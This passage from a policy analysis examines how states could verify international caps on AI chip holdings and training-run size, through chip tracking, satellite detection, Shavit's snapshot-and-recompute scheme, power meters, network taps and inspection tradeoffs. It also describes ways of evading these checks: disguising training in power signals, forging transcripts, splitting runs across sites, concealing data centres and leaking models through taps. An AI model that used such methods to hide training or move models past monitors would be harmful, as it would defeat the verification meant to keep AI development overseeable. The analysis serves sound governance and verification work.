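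Ownership data also don't show where the chips are, and a cap by location would require that information. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI's map of large data centres covered sites holding only 15% of the world's chips, though the search was limited to the biggest sites. China is the hardest large country to map. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese data in its chart of AI clusters as a lower bound because coverage is limited and information about China's computing infrastructure is scarce. It leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters.

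### Counting new chips at the factory

New chips are easier to count because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

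Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime built on this concentration. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored facility. States would by default refuse any transfer outside the regime, and would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be enough today, since nobody could build a secret factory capable of making frontier AI chips. The United States already asserts some control at the manufacturing stage. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a November 2026 US rule requires fabricators and packaging firms to get a licence before they transfer certain advanced chips made for designers the government has not approved.

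Inspectors can also check records from different stages of production against one another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much advanced processor output, packaging and memory the leading chip designers use. Inspectors with access to the companies' books could do this far more precisely. Suppose memory makers delivered 80 million gigabytes for H100s, enough for a million chips at 80 gigabytes each. If the packaging records showed only 900,000 chips, someone would have to explain where the memory for the other 100,000 went. To hide chips, a state would have to falsify the books of several companies in different countries, all by the same amount.

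Rapid growth makes it worthwhile to start tracking chips even before a treaty exists. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued and every new chip were registered from today, after two years the register would hold about 84% of all the capacity ever sold. The share would be 91% at the 3.3-fold annual growth that Emberson gives for the total stock since 2022 in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Older chips also wear out, typically after three to six years by Epoch AI's estimate.

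China's own production weakens this method, because chips made in Chinese factories do not appear in the records of TSMC or the foreign memory makers. Chinese output is still small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and that its share could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. IFP (2026) calculates that a million Nvidia H200s would give China about four times as much capacity as it could manufacture that year, which implies domestic output of roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents.

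A small share of the world's output can still be a dangerous number of chips. If China hid one year's production of 250,000 chips, it could use them to train a model with about 8×10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of peak performance. Domestic chips are also a growing share of what inspectors would have to count in China, since Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of new AI computing power. A holdings cap that included China would therefore require either inspectors inside Chinese chip factories or a halt to production there. As long as China needed foreign memory, inspectors could partly check their counts against its memory imports.

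### Tracing chips after they are sold

Once a chip leaves the factory, it may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that each of these sales creates an opportunity for smuggling. Indictments and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but nobody knows what fraction of all schemes these are.

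Official trade records help narrow the search for a state's chips. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At 2025 prices, the difference would buy roughly 100,000 H100s. The mismatch does not identify the chips or the buyers, and it was detectable only because China recorded the imports.

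Licence records, by contrast, can list chips that never arrived. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the United States approved exports of 879,868 AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but that the disclosures mark many of these orders as not shipped. Investigating a single suspected diversion can also take a long time. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that authorities have spent over two years looking into whether one Singapore cloud company diverted chips to China.

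Chips could instead report their own location. The Center for a New American Security's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes the simplest method. A trusted server sends the chip a short message, or ping, and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The check needs no information about what the chip is computing.

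CSET compared five ways of verifying a chip's location and asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only ping-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. Inventory software and inspections by video or mail were not secure enough. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings.

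That comparison concerns export controls, where the exporting country wants to know whether a chip has been diverted. The same technology would have to withstand more under a holdings cap, because the state with the motive to cheat would have the chips in its own buildings. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. CNAS says that today's commercial security features would need considerable strengthening to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Older chips would also need an added processor to take part. If a chip stopped replying, inspectors would have a reason to investigate, but they couldn't tell from that alone where it had gone.

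Scher and Thiergart say physical inspection could start immediately because it needs no new technology. Inspectors would visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Baker and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that data centres commonly have security cameras already, and suggest checking that a declared site contains no hidden rooms. Inspectors would also have to verify disposals, because a state could keep running chips it had reported scrapped. If chips last four years, a state with a million H100-equivalents would retire about 250,000 a year.

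### How large a site can stay hidden

Inspectors can count chips only at sites they know about. To find other sites, foreign governments would rely on satellites, electricity records and people willing to share information. Satellites can observe a state without its permission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what governments tell it and to plan inspections, as Wasil and colleagues point out.

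A data centre stands out from above mainly because of its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and turns nearly all of it into heat, yet fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. It would typically have tall cooling towers on the ground or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figures to show how these signs become less distinctive at smaller sizes.

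| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Data centres worldwide at or above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

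Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, if nobody tries to hide them, sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable and that detection drops sharply below that size. The 10 MW figure comes from an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). With so few small sites, and none between 3.2 and 10 MW, the test does not show where in that gap the classifier starts to fail.

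The paper includes a similar caveat, that its figure rests on a single open-research analysis. That analysis shows that detection is possible at 10 MW but does not establish the smallest detectable site. More effort might find smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than they publish. The conversion to 10,000 H100-equivalents will also change, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so a 10 MW site can hold more computing capacity.

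Electricity records are a useful second source because a data centre's consumption is high and almost flat, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But a 10 MW data centre resembles a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and the United States has at least 137 such mines. A 100 kW data centre resembles any of millions of ordinary customers. The utility also has to cooperate, and its records may not show a site that generates its own power. Satellites and power records are still worth combining, because a building that looks ordinary from above may have an unusual electricity bill.

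States can also try to hide these signals deliberately. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though concealing 100,000 would be difficult. They say this range is very uncertain, and it is based on judgement rather than measurement. Baker and colleagues also expect inspectors to struggle to find a site with strong operational security. However, they note that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and suppliers' records of those components could reveal a site.

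A large secret site also needs many people to build and run it. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying and protecting insiders who report violations, and cite the American financial regulator's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million for exposing misconduct at Merrill Lynch, which settled for $415 million in 2016. A government running a secret programme could stop its staff from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular interviews in person. Whistleblowers are least likely to expose small sites, which satellites also miss, because fewer people know about them.

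Koopmanschap and Barten find that the published proposals concentrate on monitoring declared facilities. According to their tables, two of the four drafts that set numerical limits, those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre, include no method for finding hidden facilities.

### Why a run cap needs the same count

A cap on training runs may seem to avoid the need to find every chip, since it limits only what the chips do. The argument that it needs the count anyway is short:

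1. A run cap forbids runs above a certain size anywhere in a state, including at sites that nobody has declared.
2. Inspectors can measure the computation in a run only if they know which chips to monitor.
3. Enough undeclared chips, running for long enough, can complete a run above the cap.
4. Inspectors can therefore confirm compliance only if they have good reason to think that the state has too few undeclared chips for such a run.

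The second premise is the most open to challenge. An informant might reveal an illegal run before anyone found the chips, and a model that performed far better than any legal one would arouse suspicion. But a government could keep both the run and the model secret, and others could notice the model's abilities only after it had been trained. Scher and Thiergart's method depends on locating the chips first, then checking that the known ones are not being used for a large run.

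How few chips is "too few" follows from the formula for a training run:

undeclared chips allowed = run cap ÷ (peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds)

The table applies it to H100s running for a year at 40% of peak. The third column shows the number of chips as a share of an illustrative holdings cap of one million H100-equivalents.

| Run cap (FLOP) | Undeclared H100s that could reach it in a year | Share of a 1 million holdings cap | Chance of finding them at one site |
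|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 80 | 0.008% | Very low |
| 10^25 | 800 | 0.08% | Low |
| 10^26 | 8,000 | 0.8% | Near the limit of detection |
| 10^27 | 80,000 | 8% | Good, unless the state conceals the site |

To enforce the 10^24 FLOP cap in Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors would have to be sure that a state had fewer than 80 undeclared H100s, and 80 would fit in one shipping container. Of the caps in the table, only 10^27 FLOP corresponds to a site that satellites could be expected to find. A state could also split a run across several sites. With the 1.5-fold loss that Epoch AI calculates for eight sites, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 1,500 H100s at each site, well below the size that satellites reliably detect.

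A limit on training runs requires both counting a state's chips and checking what the declared chips are doing, while a limit on chip holdings requires no check on training.

### How much error a holdings cap can tolerate

The third column suggests that a holdings cap can tolerate much larger errors than a run cap. If a state is allowed a million H100-equivalents and hides 8,000 more, it exceeds its holdings cap by less than 1%, which barely changes the balance between states or the time a breakout would take. A training run on those 8,000 chips alone could exceed a run cap of 10^26 FLOP.

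This holds only if the holdings cap is high and its purpose is to limit total capacity. By the earlier calculation, a holdings cap would have to be about 24,000 H100s for a breakout run of 10^26 FLOP to take four months. At that cap, 8,000 hidden chips would add a third to the state's capacity and cut the run from four months to three. If the cap is instead meant to prevent any run above 10^26 FLOP, hidden chips matter just as much as they would under a run cap.

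Public data on China's chips are too imprecise to check compliance with even a generous cap on holdings. Adding Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips to the 1.12 million it attributes to Chinese customers gives a total of 1.4 to 2.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so these figures can't show whether China was over a cap of 2 million. Inspectors with access to Chinese data centres and purchase records could narrow the range a great deal, but they would start with an uncertainty far larger than the 10 to 20% by which navies exceeded their tonnage limits.

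If inspectors could reliably track new chips, the hidden stock would stop growing and would wear out within about six years. But algorithms would keep improving. If they became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 8,000 H100s a year to train today would need only about 300 H100s for a year by three years from now, so a hidden stock could become more dangerous even as its chips failed.

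## Checking the size of a training run

Under a limit on individual training runs, inspectors who have counted a state's chips must then establish that no declared chip was used in a run above the limit, and that jobs declared as separate were not parts of one larger run.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues split the problem into claims that inspectors can check one at a time. The claims are that developers described their declared work accurately, that this work obeys the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that the state has no hidden data centres. Only the last claim depends on the chip count. A state that wants to cheat will target the weakest check, so the whole system detects violations about as reliably as that check does.

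### Snapshots and recomputed samples

Much of this research builds on the scheme that Shavit proposed in 2023. A chip in a training run holds part of the model's parameters in its memory, and those numbers are the product of everything the run has done so far. The scheme uses them as evidence:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly freezes the chip, copies the parameters to storage and records a hash of the copy. A hash is a short fingerprint that, in practice, only identical data will reproduce.
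2. The developer keeps a transcript of each run, with the training data in order, the settings, the random seed and versions of the model saved along the way. Inspectors receive hashes of the transcript.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a registry, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the recorded hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce the transcript of the run it came from.
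5. On computers that both sides trust, inspectors redo a few stretches of training between one saved version and the next. The results should nearly match, though hardware noise prevents an exact match.
6. If the transcript holds up, it shows how much computation the run used.

The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless parameters just before each snapshot.

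Shavit gives a formula for how many chips inspectors must examine. With his settings (one snapshot per chip every ten days, and a 90% chance of detection within 30 days), it simplifies to

chips inspected per year ≈ 885 × A / H

where A is the FLOP that all the monitored chips could do in a day and H is the size of run that inspectors are looking for. Snapshots from the first H FLOP prove nothing, because the run was still legal then, so the formula only guarantees catching runs that reach 2H.

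Shavit calculated that in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching training runs of about 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. With about 50 million H100-equivalents in the world, the same calculation gives about 380 inspectors for 10^25 FLOP, 38 for 10^26 and 3,800 for 10^24, the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft. Twice as many inspectors would be needed to catch a run when it reaches the cap rather than when it reaches twice the cap.

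Some parts of the scheme have precedents. For example, Nvidia has used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. The logging firmware is only a proposal, though, and many chips already sold lack the security features it would need. The recomputation step has a deeper problem, since researchers have published attacks that pass the original version of the test with false transcripts. Shavit's scheme needs a stronger version, because a government might spend more on forging a transcript than on the run itself, but he leaves this as an open problem.

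Later work has suggested extra tests, such as requiring a random order for the training data and checking that the model remembers its most recent data best. Baker and colleagues report only limited experiments with these tests. A fixed random order also does not suit reinforcement learning, which creates its data during training.

### A worked example of sampling

Recomputation is cheap because inspectors only need to find one false entry. Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s logs a year's work in chip-hours, which makes 876 million entries. At 40% of peak speed, one chip-hour is about 1.4×10^18 FLOP. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes 70 million chip-hours, or 8% of the log, and the operator has to cover them with false entries. If inspectors recheck n entries at random and a share p of the log is false, then

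chance of catching at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Hidden run (FLOP) | False share of the log | Chance with 100 entries rechecked | With 1,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.08% | 8% | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 10^25 | 0.8% | 55% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10^26 | 8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Ten thousand entries are about 0.001% of the log. For a hidden run that makes up a given share of the log, the chance of detection depends on how many entries inspectors recheck, and hardly at all on what fraction of the log they recheck. At a site ten times larger, the same run would make up a tenth of that share, so inspectors would need ten times as many checks to have the same chance of detecting it.

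The table assumes that a recheck always exposes a false entry. If forgeries were good enough to pass nine rechecks out of ten, the chance of catching a 10^25 FLOP run with 1,000 checks would fall from over 99.9% to 55%. Rechecking also takes more computing than one would expect from the number of entries. The chips in a large run share one model, so inspectors would have to redo a stretch of training on enough hardware to hold all of it.

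Honest mistakes also limit these checks. If one true entry in 10,000 failed to reproduce because of a hardware fault, 10,000 checks would produce about one false accusation. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a monitoring system for rival states, warns that a cheat could pass off a real violation as a malfunction. It proposes that both sides agree beforehand on a series of deeper investigations that ends by attributing each mismatch to error or malice.

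### Several jobs that form one run

Rechecking entries does not catch a developer who trains one model in instalments, each below the cap, because every entry is true.

Shavit proposes requiring every training run to start from parameters that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed. Inspectors can generate the same parameters and compare them with the run's starting point, so a run that starts from a partly trained model fails the check. Applied strictly, this rule would also forbid ordinary fine-tuning, so a treaty would probably need an exception under which the developer names the parent model and inspectors add the computation used to train it to the run's total.

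The same rule should help against training spread over several sites. In DiLoCo, each site begins a new round from the average of all the sites' parameters. An operator that declared only one site's work could not explain where that average came from, so an accurate transcript would lead inspectors to the other sites.

An inspector cannot tell from one chip's share of the parameters whether it came from a large run or a small one, so developers would need transcripts for every training job, however small, on the sampled chips. Chips also run other programs, such as climate models, and Shavit found no straightforward way to tell these apart from training. He would exempt some chips at first, and those chips could then run any program, including training. The rule also misses distillation from an older model, because the new model starts from random parameters. To close that gap, a treaty would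 have to count the computation used to produce the training data, as Aguirre's proposal does.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six ways of gathering evidence, any one of which could in principle check compliance on its own if fully implemented. Shavit's snapshots belong with the security features built into chips, and his recomputed samples also work alongside external sensors.

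| Layer | How it could expose an oversized run | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the code, data and models they ran | Commercial features from several chip makers, and a limited open-source version of the signed records | Resistance to a government that has the chips in its own buildings |
| Network taps | Devices copy traffic between chips for comparison with declared work | Designs and software simulations | Tested devices and methods of analysis. The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
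| Analog sensors | Power and other readings show whether declared work accounts for the chips' time | Meters, chip-level tests and simulations | Reliable estimates of how much chip time a job should need |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report the run | Precedents in other fields | Evidence that they work against a determined state |
| Interviews | Staff contradict the declaration | Precedents in other fields | A reliable way to catch practised liars |
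| National intelligence | Agencies find the run themselves | Agencies already do this | Findings that other governments can check |

The chip-based layer gives the most direct view of the computation but is probably the hardest to secure. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of the relevant security technology. Makers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

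If each of the six layers had an even chance of missing a violation, and the chances were independent, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But they are not fully independent, because three of them rely on people who know something about the violation. A small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat all three at once. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and a team that large would find secrecy difficult, but Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of staff a project needs.

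### Unexplained chip time

Recomputation can show that a declared job is genuine, but not how long it took. A developer could claim 1,000 chip-hours for work that needed 900 and use the other 100 for a secret run. Inspectors would therefore estimate how much chip time each declared job should need and compare the total with the time the chips were running. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting.

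Estimating the size of a training run from chip-hours is imprecise because chips run at less than 1% to about 90% of their peak speed, depending on the job, the hardware and the skill of the engineers. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 10% accounting error would leave 88 million chip-hours a year unexplained, enough for a run of about 1.2×10^26 FLOP. To rule out a secret run of 10^24 FLOP, the error would have to be below 0.08%.

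Baker and colleagues accept that external sensors suit agreements in which a small undeclared fraction does not matter much. At a single large site, that is true of a cap of 10^27 FLOP but not of a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

### Power meters and network taps in 2026

Power use is a cheaper clue. In ordinary training, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Serving customers doesn't produce a steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for tracking the rhythm as it drifts, using a meter outside the operator's control.

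On simulated data, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute observations, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each update, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93–267% more computation to train an equally good model.

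A meter of this kind detects training but does not measure the size of a run, though it could set an upper bound. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 290 days at 40% of peak to reach 10^26 FLOP, so if the meter detected training on only 100 days of the year, the site had almost certainly not finished such a run. This method would not work for reinforcement learning, because most of the computation resembles serving customers. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that other programs with a regular cycle would trigger the meter, and that they had no measurements from a real multi-chip facility.

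Two other tests from 2026 measured closer to the chip. One used a probe clamped around the power cables and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. The other used the chip's own sensors and reached 98.2%, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings from Nvidia H200 chips, including some of training hidden within work declared as serving customers. Recordings like these let researchers test detectors on data from real hardware before anyone installs them at a whole site.

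Network taps copy the data that passes along a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing them on every link between a data centre and the outside world. Each device removes the parts of a message that could hide a signal, sends messages out on a fixed schedule, and gives inspectors a hash of the contents, which the operator keeps. Inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility that repeats the computation. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would catch misreporting of 0.1% of the records with 96% confidence, using the same formula as the example above.

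A tap at the boundary is meant to keep the finished model from leaving the building, but it does not stop a secret run or measure its size. The operator could still hide information in the model's answers to customers, because inspectors have to tolerate small differences when they repeat the computation. In the worst case, 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues think that exactly reproducible answers could close most of this gap.

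A government could also leave the model in the data centre and use it there, sending out only short results. Taps on the links between chips would provide better evidence about training, and Cankaya and colleagues say they are working on them.

The boundary device is still a design. Its software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 1/2,500 of the capacity of a typical 100-gigabit link at the edge of a data centre. Faster equipment for similar tasks already exists. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design also assumes that guards and sensors can stop the operator from using any other channel.

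*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* aims for a similar system that states could install on existing hardware within weeks or months. The system should cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, as much as the monitored hardware. The draft argues that checking only the total FLOP of training runs would not be enough, because that would reveal little about compliance with other likely rules, such as a ban on unapproved models. The proposed system would instead record enough to identify every use of a model. States that wanted only a run cap could collect less detail, but they would probably still need the taps, the guards and the trusted computers.

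### Five years of serious effort

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. States would need purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that all parties had checked. This is an expert judgement, and it covers a broader task than verifying a cap on individual training runs.

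Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could spread training over many sites with little loss, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. A high run cap that covered only commercial data centres might therefore be verifiable sooner. The assumption about distributed training looks less pessimistic than it did in 2025, since Google has trained a model across four regions.

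The five years have probably not begun. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and a further $2–10 million expected for related hardware. The 2026 experiments show progress on individual parts, but the power-meter study used simulated data and the boundary tap has no hardware version yet.

Better algorithms would also make the cap less restrictive while states waited for the equipment. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, then after five years a developer could use 10^26 FLOP to train a model as capable as one that takes 2.4×10^28 FLOP now.

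### Run checks compared with the chip count

| Claim | Can inspectors check it now? | Equipment and access | Main remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declared site has the chips it reports | Yes | Inspectors inside the building, and cameras | Chips removed or falsely scrapped between visits |
| The state has no large hidden site | Partly | Satellites, power records, sales records and informants | Sites below about 10,000 H100s, or larger ones that the state conceals |
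| A declared run stayed under the cap | Partly, if the developer cooperates | Transcripts, and trusted computers to repeat samples | Forged transcripts and exaggerated chip time |
| No declared chip joined a larger run | No | Logging, taps or sensors at every site | Unexplained chip time, which grows with the size of the site |
| Separate jobs were not one run | No | A verified starting point and history for every training job | Distillation, and work on exempt chips |

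The timing of an inspection matters much more for runs than for chips. A chip that inspectors miss this year will probably still be there next year, but a training run can be over in a few weeks. If nobody was logging the chips during the run, inspectors may have to rely on the developer's records and staff. Monitoring therefore provides evidence only about the period since its installation. Shavit suggests that companies start before any treaty exists, by publishing hashes of the transcripts of their large runs. The hashes would not prove that the companies had trained nothing else, but they would give inspectors something to check later.

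## What each kind of inspection reveals

Rivals can learn nothing about a training run from a published hash, but most other checks reveal information that the inspected state would rather keep secret. An inspector who walks through a data centre to count its chips also learns its location and size. An inspector who repeats part of a training run needs the developer's code and data. Inspections that reassure a rival may therefore also help it in a war or an arms race.

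### The tradeoff between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states keep buying weapons when agreed limits would leave both sides better off. Fear of cheating is only part of the explanation, because a state could admit enough inspectors to make any cheating visible. It usually refuses because the inspectors would see other secrets too.

Their model has two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches it. Leaving out a small discount for future payoffs, the first state will keep to a deal if

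[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that one short burst of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a burst that fails. S is the benefit the deal creates, all of which the watching state could offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheat is with the new weapons than if it is caught, and k is the cost of trying.

Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 30 and k is 0.5. The right-hand side is 2.5, so monitoring has to catch about 17% of failed attempts. If the weapons were worth twice as much to the cheat (G = 60), monitoring would have to catch 50%. The more a forbidden AI model would be worth to a cheat, the more intrusive the inspection must be.

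Inspection can also reveal too much. Past some point, the inspecting state knows enough to gain more by attacking, or by building weapons suited to the weaknesses it has seen, than by keeping the deal. If that point comes before monitoring is good enough to deter cheating, no level of inspection will work. If inspection revealed only compliance, the model implies that the two states could always reach a deal, even if one could arm very fast and the other could respond only slowly. By that logic, a breakout time of three days would not by itself rule out an AI treaty, but this assumes inspectors could always detect cheating.

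Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq in the 1990s. United Nations inspectors looking for banned weapons wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the visits, and American officials took this as evidence of weapons that Iraq no longer had. Many accounts attribute the obstruction to Saddam's wish to make Iran believe he was still armed. Coe and Vaynman favour the explanation that Iraq was protecting the regime's security, partly because captured recordings show officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to it.

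How much secret information an inspection exposes depends on what else is kept at the site. Coe and Vaynman call this other information "colocated" secrets. Inspectors checking a ban on producing bomb-grade material have to visit a few large plants, while those checking a ban on turning that material into weapons could have to visit many military bases. Counting chips seems closer to the first kind of inspection, and checking what the chips compute seems closer to the second.

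Harack and colleagues apply the idea to AI and expect the tradeoff to be worse when the information is more sensitive and when inspectors see more than they need. The tradeoff also depends on what foreign intelligence agencies can find out by themselves, since inspection reveals nothing new to a rival that already knows everything the inspectors would see.

### Disclosures from counting chips and from checking runs

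A workload inspection checks what chips compute, for example by recomputing samples to enforce a run cap. The table compares workload inspections with chip counts. Its last column assumes that software does the checking and reports only whether the run obeyed the rule.

| What a rival could learn | Chip count on site | Workload inspection, records open to inspectors | Workload inspection, yes-or-no result |
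|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity and its growth | Yes | Yes, because the check also needs a count | Yes, for the same reason |
| Locations, and so possible targets | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the state can move sealed hardware after the count |
| Suppliers | Yes, from serial numbers and purchase records | Yes | Yes |
| Model size and training methods | Hints, from the chip types and the network | Yes | Only whether the run obeyed the rule |
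| Training data | No | Yes | No |
| Customers | Sometimes, if tenants have their own halls | Yes, if inspectors check inference | No |
| Military and intelligence tasks | Only that a military site has chips | Yes | No, if the software works as designed |

The first three rows matter. Outside estimates of China's stock of chips vary almost twofold, and Washington would learn the true figure from an honest count. Inspectors who recorded serial numbers could also trace smuggled chips back to their first buyers, and the United States could then close the smuggling routes.

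Counting a state's weapons or chips can hurt a weak state more than a strong one. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed arms inspections partly because some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. Ministers also feared that if France learned of the shortages, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A government that exaggerates its AI capacity to reassure allies or deter enemies would have the same reason to refuse a chip count.

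Locations matter because data centres have become military targets. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The struck sites were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

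Iran would probably have learned little new from a treaty inspection about where Amazon's data centres were. Amazon doesn't usually say how many it has, but an IT professor told AP that such massive facilities are hard to hide. Information about who used them mattered more. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because Amazon hosts American military work there. Amazon would not discuss this. An enemy could get a list of buildings from a chip count, and could learn from a workload inspection which of them to hit first.

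The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. These would be harder to bomb and harder for satellites to find, so a treaty would have to rely more on what governments declare.

The most damaging thing a workload inspection could expose is the developer's training methods. The transcript of a run contains nearly everything a competitor needs to copy it. If the copied method were three times as efficient as the competitor's own, the competitor would gain as much training capacity as if it had tripled its chips. The leak would also make a fixed cap on run size less restrictive for everyone, because developers could train more capable models within the same cap.

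Some workload checks would also expose chip makers. If the checks relied on security features inside the chips, rival states would want to confirm that nobody had planted a back door during manufacture. Harack and colleagues say this would mean close scrutiny of the leading chip designers and factories, which are highly protective of their trade secrets. Counting finished chips requires much less scrutiny, because inspectors can do it at the factory exit.

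The harm also depends on who receives the findings. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires its technical body to pass everything it collects, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The standard agreement for International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections of nuclear sites requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets. A neutral inspectorate that reported only compliance would in principle remove the tradeoff. But Coe and Vaynman point out that states must trust it to report violations and to keep out spies, and the inspectors in Iraq failed to keep out the CIA.

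### A data centre whose existence is secret

These comparisons support the common view that counting chips reveals less than checking what they do. This is clearly true at a commercial data centre that anyone can find on a map. It is less certain at a classified site, for example if an intelligence agency runs 20,000 H100s at a location its government has never acknowledged.

If a treaty body tracked chips from the factory, it would find that 20,000 chips had reached the country but were in none of the declared buildings. The government could explain the gap, which would reveal the site's existence and size, or refuse and appear to be cheating. If inspectors then asked to count the chips in person, the government would also have to reveal the site's location, the most important secret about it.

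The government faces the same choice under a run cap, because inspectors need the same chip count to rule out an illegal run. The 20,000 chips could do about 2.5×10^26 FLOP in a year at 40% of peak speed. A run cap would reveal less classified information only if the parties agreed to exempt classified sites from inspection, and then it would not constrain runs at those sites.

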